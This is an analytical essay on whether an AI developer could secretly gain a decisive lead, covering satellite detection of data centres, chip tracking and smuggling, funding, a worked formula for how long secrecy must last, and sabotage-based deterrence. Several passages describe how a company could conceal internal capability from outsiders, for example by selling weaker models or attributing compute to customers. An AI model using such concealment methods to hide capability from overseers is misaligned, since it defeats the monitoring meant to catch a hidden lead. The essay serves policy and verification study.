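Both 2025 pieces mention that the secret could also fail if training such powerful systems requires interaction with millions of customers, because developers would then have to release them. Kokotajlo doesn't expect this, but says it would be great if he were wrong.

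### What data centres reveal

The forum post argues that a data centre running powerful internal agents looks much like one serving weaker models to customers. Most of the construction would also be finished before an intelligence explosion began, so no sudden burst of building would give it away. Satellite images can show that a company owns an enormous data centre, but not what the chips inside are doing.

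Large AI data centres are hard to hide. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, and only about 500 data centres in the world have a capacity above 10 megawatts. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (late 2025), Epoch AI projected that the largest training run two years later could use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s. That many H100s would draw more than 3,000 megawatts, though newer chips do the same work with less power.

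Outside researchers can follow much of this construction without secret information. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch combines land use maps, permits for gas turbines and images of cooling equipment to estimate a site's computing power. Epoch was able to follow xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis even though the company had put the turbines across the state border in Mississippi. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check, because published lists of data centres vary in completeness and accuracy.

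Public data on AI computing capacity still has large gaps. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. Most of the rest is missing because Epoch concentrates on the largest sites and generally leaves out those that opened before 2024, not because it was deliberately hidden.

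The owners of AI chips are easier to identify than the chips' locations. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use an earlier count by Epoch, which located only 15 percent of 20.2 million advanced AI chips but traced 78 percent (15.7 million) to the companies that owned them. China held about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million, and smaller companies and unknown owners held the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner.

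China's total is especially uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into the country by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The low end of the range is close to what indictments and news investigations have documented. Individual investigations usually find much less. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organisation that studies illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. If these estimates are right, outsiders know that Chinese developers have a large amount of unreported computing power but can't estimate the amount to within a factor of five.

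### How soon would anyone find a secret site?

Researchers have estimated how large a hidden project could be more often than how many months it would take to find, but construction times give some idea of the latter. The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and are visible for much of that time. A government watching a region closely should therefore notice a new site of that size before it opens, provided that analysts recognise it. The cases of Dimona and the Syrian reactor show that they may not.

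According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellite surveillance can reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. They expect detection to become harder as AI systems need less computing power, because investigators would have to distinguish ever smaller facilities from ordinary buildings. They think detection will become unmanageable sooner than the other two tasks they consider, monitoring known facilities and tracking newly made chips. Today's leading projects are far above 10 megawatts, so this is a problem for later years.

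Images are also only one source of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists information from suppliers, social media posts, news reports and inspections of suspect sites. Suppliers can be useful because a data centre needs many specialised components besides chips. Secret nuclear plants also needed specialised components, which made them harder to hide.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, has the most detailed estimate of how much AI computing power a country could hide. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to put nearly all AI chips in data centres that both can inspect. A reader commenting on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the project's estimate that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (80 percent confidence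 interval) without giving Washington unambiguous evidence. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, a secret project with 1.5 percent of the world's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

These figures are reassuring only if, as the scenario assumes, the two governments share sales records, send auditors to chip factories and monitor what known data centres do. Without such an agreement, a large company would not have to hide a data centre, because it could do secret research in a known one. The team behind the scenario disagreed about secret projects while writing it, and says that it remains very uncertain.

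Outsiders might still ask whether a company's public products account for all its computing power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that it could be suspicious, for example, if a major AI developer claimed to be using $1 billion worth of computing power for weather simulations. According to the forum post, the public would find such discrepancies very hard to calculate, because it would have to know how much computing each model needs and how heavily customers use it. And now that more than a billion people use AI, a company could plausibly attribute almost any amount of computing power to its customers. For an established company, the detection delay therefore depends much more on leaks, spies and its own announcements than on satellites.

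### Who would pay?

A company that stops showing its best work may find it harder to raise money. The forum post gives a plausible cost range of $70 million to $2 trillion for an intelligence explosion, with $10 billion to $100 billion as its main scenario. The full range is so wide that it is little more than a guess. For comparison, private investors paid about $21 billion in today's money for the Channel Tunnel between Britain and France, and energy companies spent $54 billion on the Gorgon gas project in Australia. OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025.

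But investors in the tunnel knew what they were buying. A secretive AI company would have to ask for similar amounts while withholding the main evidence that its research was working. The forum post suggests that the company could keep selling weaker models, or sell limited access to a better one in an industry such as finance where intellectual work is very profitable. The company might also show its best models privately to a few large investors, but each one would add to the risk of a leak.

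One reader of the post questioned whether investors would value a small lead, since customers can often use slightly worse models that cost much less. The author replied that companies already raise a great deal of money despite this competition. That is true, but those companies have been publishing their results.

Governments don't need to please investors. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the United States fund a Manhattan Project-like program to develop AGI. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that such an effort could bring forward the growth in computing power by about two years. Government money would solve the funding problem, but officials would learn about the project, so a company hiding from regulation could not use this solution.

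### How many months would be enough?

The forum post's last major premise is that AI systems could become extremely powerful within a few months, before society noticed and adjusted. Whether a few months would be enough depends on how fast the leader was moving compared with everyone else.

Epoch's index gives a rough way to compare the gaps people talk about. In September 2026, Epoch found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or just under 1.2 points a month.

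| Gap | Months at that pace | Index points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2's record over the previous best | About 4 | 5 |
| Kokotajlo's guess at the time between a capability first existing and its public announcement | 3 to 9 | 3.5 to 10.5 |
| American lead over China | About 7 | About 8 |

The figure for the American lead comes from the America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*. The institute is an advocacy group that wants stronger action against China, but its figure falls within Amodei's range of 6 to 12 months. The institute argues that the lead might be much larger if Chinese developers did not use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Outsiders can't easily distil a model they can't access, so keeping a model internal could lengthen a lead as well as conceal it.

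Kokotajlo's range is a guess about AI companies in general, and individual gaps may be shorter. The gap for Claude Mythos Preview was about six weeks, not counting its training. Index points are also a poor measure of power, because a company could be well ahead in one area, such as hacking, but only slightly ahead on an average of many tests.

Hiding a model for nine months doesn't by itself make its owner's lead grow. If all developers improve at the same rate and all of them hold models back, the distance between them stays the same. A small lead can become decisive only if the leader speeds up more than its rivals do. In that case, the time T from the start of the acceleration until the leader is safe is:

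**T = (L − l) / (s − r)**

Here L is the lead that would be decisive and l is the lead at the start, both in months of progress at the ordinary pace. The leader's research runs at s times that pace and its rivals' at r times. Suppose L is 24, l is 4 and the rivals do not speed up, so r is 1. If s is 5, the leader gains 4 months of progress on its rivals every month, and its lead becomes decisive after 5 months.

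Suppose also that rivals need 3 months to respond effectively after they find out. This is the response delay, R, in the inequality D + R ≥ T. The next table compares the outcomes if rivals find out at once, after 3 months or after 9 months. The last two are the ends of Kokotajlo's range.

| Speed of the leader's research | Time until it is safe | Rivals know at once | Rivals know after 3 months | Rivals know after 9 months |
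|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the ordinary pace | 20 months | In time | In time | In time |
| 3 times | 10 months | In time | In time | Too late |
| 5 times | 5 months | In time | Too late | Too late |
| 10 times | 2.2 months | Too late | Too late | Too late |

Secrecy changes the outcome only in the middle of this table. With these numbers, nine months of secrecy makes a difference when research runs between about 2.7 and 7.7 times as fast as usual, and three months only between about 4.3 and 7.7 times. At twice the usual pace, nine months is not nearly enough. At ten times, the leader could work in the open because nobody would have time to stop it.

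The example favours the leader in two ways. First, Kokotajlo's gap ends when the public hears about a capability, but he expects China to know sooner. If rival spies found out after one month, secrecy would matter only if research ran at least six times as fast as usual. Second, rivals would probably be automating their own research too. If their research ran at three times the usual pace and the leader's at five, the leader would need 10 months instead of 5, and three months of secrecy would no longer be enough.

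How much AI will speed up research is disputed. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider a century of technological progress happening in a decade, an average speed-up of ten times. But they are describing technology in general, whereas the example requires one developer's AI research to outpace everyone else's. If all the leading companies shared the speed-up, the gaps between them would stay about the same, at least when measured in time.

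A company that sped up this much would also have trouble behaving normally in public. According to the forum post, if companies keep the same release schedule while their research accelerates, outsiders will see larger jumps between models. At the recent pace, a company releasing a model every four months would improve on its previous model by nearly 5 points each time. If its research ran five times as fast, each improvement would be about 23 points. To avoid attention, the company would have to sell models much weaker than its best, and competitors might then overtake it in the market.

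Even a two-year lead in AI might not be decisive against a country with nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not provide a reliable way to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces in a first strike, or a perfect defence against them (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House). Nobody could test such an attack under real conditions, and the defender could respond with decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. If Fearon is right, the leading country would also need to build many new weapons and factories, which are much harder to hide than software, and even those might not make it safe.

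### What suspicion alone could do

Rivals might act before they were sure that another country had a decisive lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each major power threatens to sabotage any rival project that could give its owner a decisive advantage. A government that expects such sabotage has little reason to start the project. Hendrycks and his co-authors say they are not advocating attacks and that this situation may soon exist whether or not anyone plans it.

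*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how the threatened sabotage can escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centres or the factories that supply their chips. It cites earlier sabotage of nuclear programmes in Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea. These precedents are mixed, since North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway.

Data centres are vulnerable to attack. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. The attack caused structural damage, interrupted the power supply, and led to water damage from the fire suppression systems. Iranian state media said Iran targeted one site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Iran was retaliating during a conflict, so the attack is evidence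 that governments will strike data centres, but not that they would start a conflict to stop an AI project.

MAIM works only if governments can see what they are trying to deter. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in response to the proposal that AI progress is hard to observe. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* similarly says that stability depends on each side being able to see enough of the other's work and to sabotage it. Rivals can see a new data centre, but they would have to deter what happens inside it. Deterrence was easier to apply to the missile silos in China's deserts because their purpose was obvious from above.

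A credible threat of sabotage would also change the incentive to hide. If saboteurs could act within two weeks instead of three months, even the project in the example running at ten times the ordinary pace would have to hide, though three months of secrecy would be enough. Slower projects would need to hide for longer than before. The threat could therefore discourage some developers and drive others to conceal their work.

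When a country could be concealing its strength, rivals may attack it even if it has nothing to hide. Debs and Monteiro's model predicts this for secret weapons programmes, and AI makes such an attack more likely in one respect, because rivals would struggle to disprove a suspicion. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that military and civilian AI systems are often functionally identical. To tell them apart, inspectors would need access to military and economic secrets that governments are reluctant to share.

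Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, emphasises that stability depends on what leaders believe about a technology. Even if a disarming first strike is impossible, a government might attack because it fears that a rival will soon be capable of one. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, similarly writes that a state in that position may feel an "imperative to strike first". A state that exaggerated its lead could therefore be in as much danger as one that really had the lead it claimed.

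Mueller describes three ways to avoid being attacked: making an attack unlikely to succeed, threatening retaliation and offering reassurance. The first favours hiding facilities and the third favours openness, so they can conflict. A country that hides its data centres makes them harder to hit, but its rivals may then doubt any assurance about what it is doing there. Threatening retaliation is also a weak deterrent to covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to blame.

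Defences against sabotage could make a suspected lead more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert methods, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes. A government that suspected a hidden lead would then have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war. Britain and France faced a similar choice over the Rhineland and did nothing, though they knew much more about what Germany had done than such a government would know about its rival's AI.

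Experts disagree about whether a faster race would help. In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments may misjudge one another's capabilities and intentions. She says a faster and more transparent race might be safer because it would shorten that period. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, since hurried competitors neglect safety and security. In the worked example, speed also leaves rivals less time to find out and respond. Kreps's argument therefore depends heavily on the race being transparent, and the developers with the largest leads would have the most reason to prevent that.

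Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he thought that announcing progress would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can regardless. He wants companies to promise not to develop AGI in secret and to publish what their internal models can do once the models reach agreed scores. He would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to any model that a company is still using internally. He thinks this would give away little, because China would already know most of what the companies published. If he is wrong and the secret would have held, publishing it could warn rivals in time for them to act.
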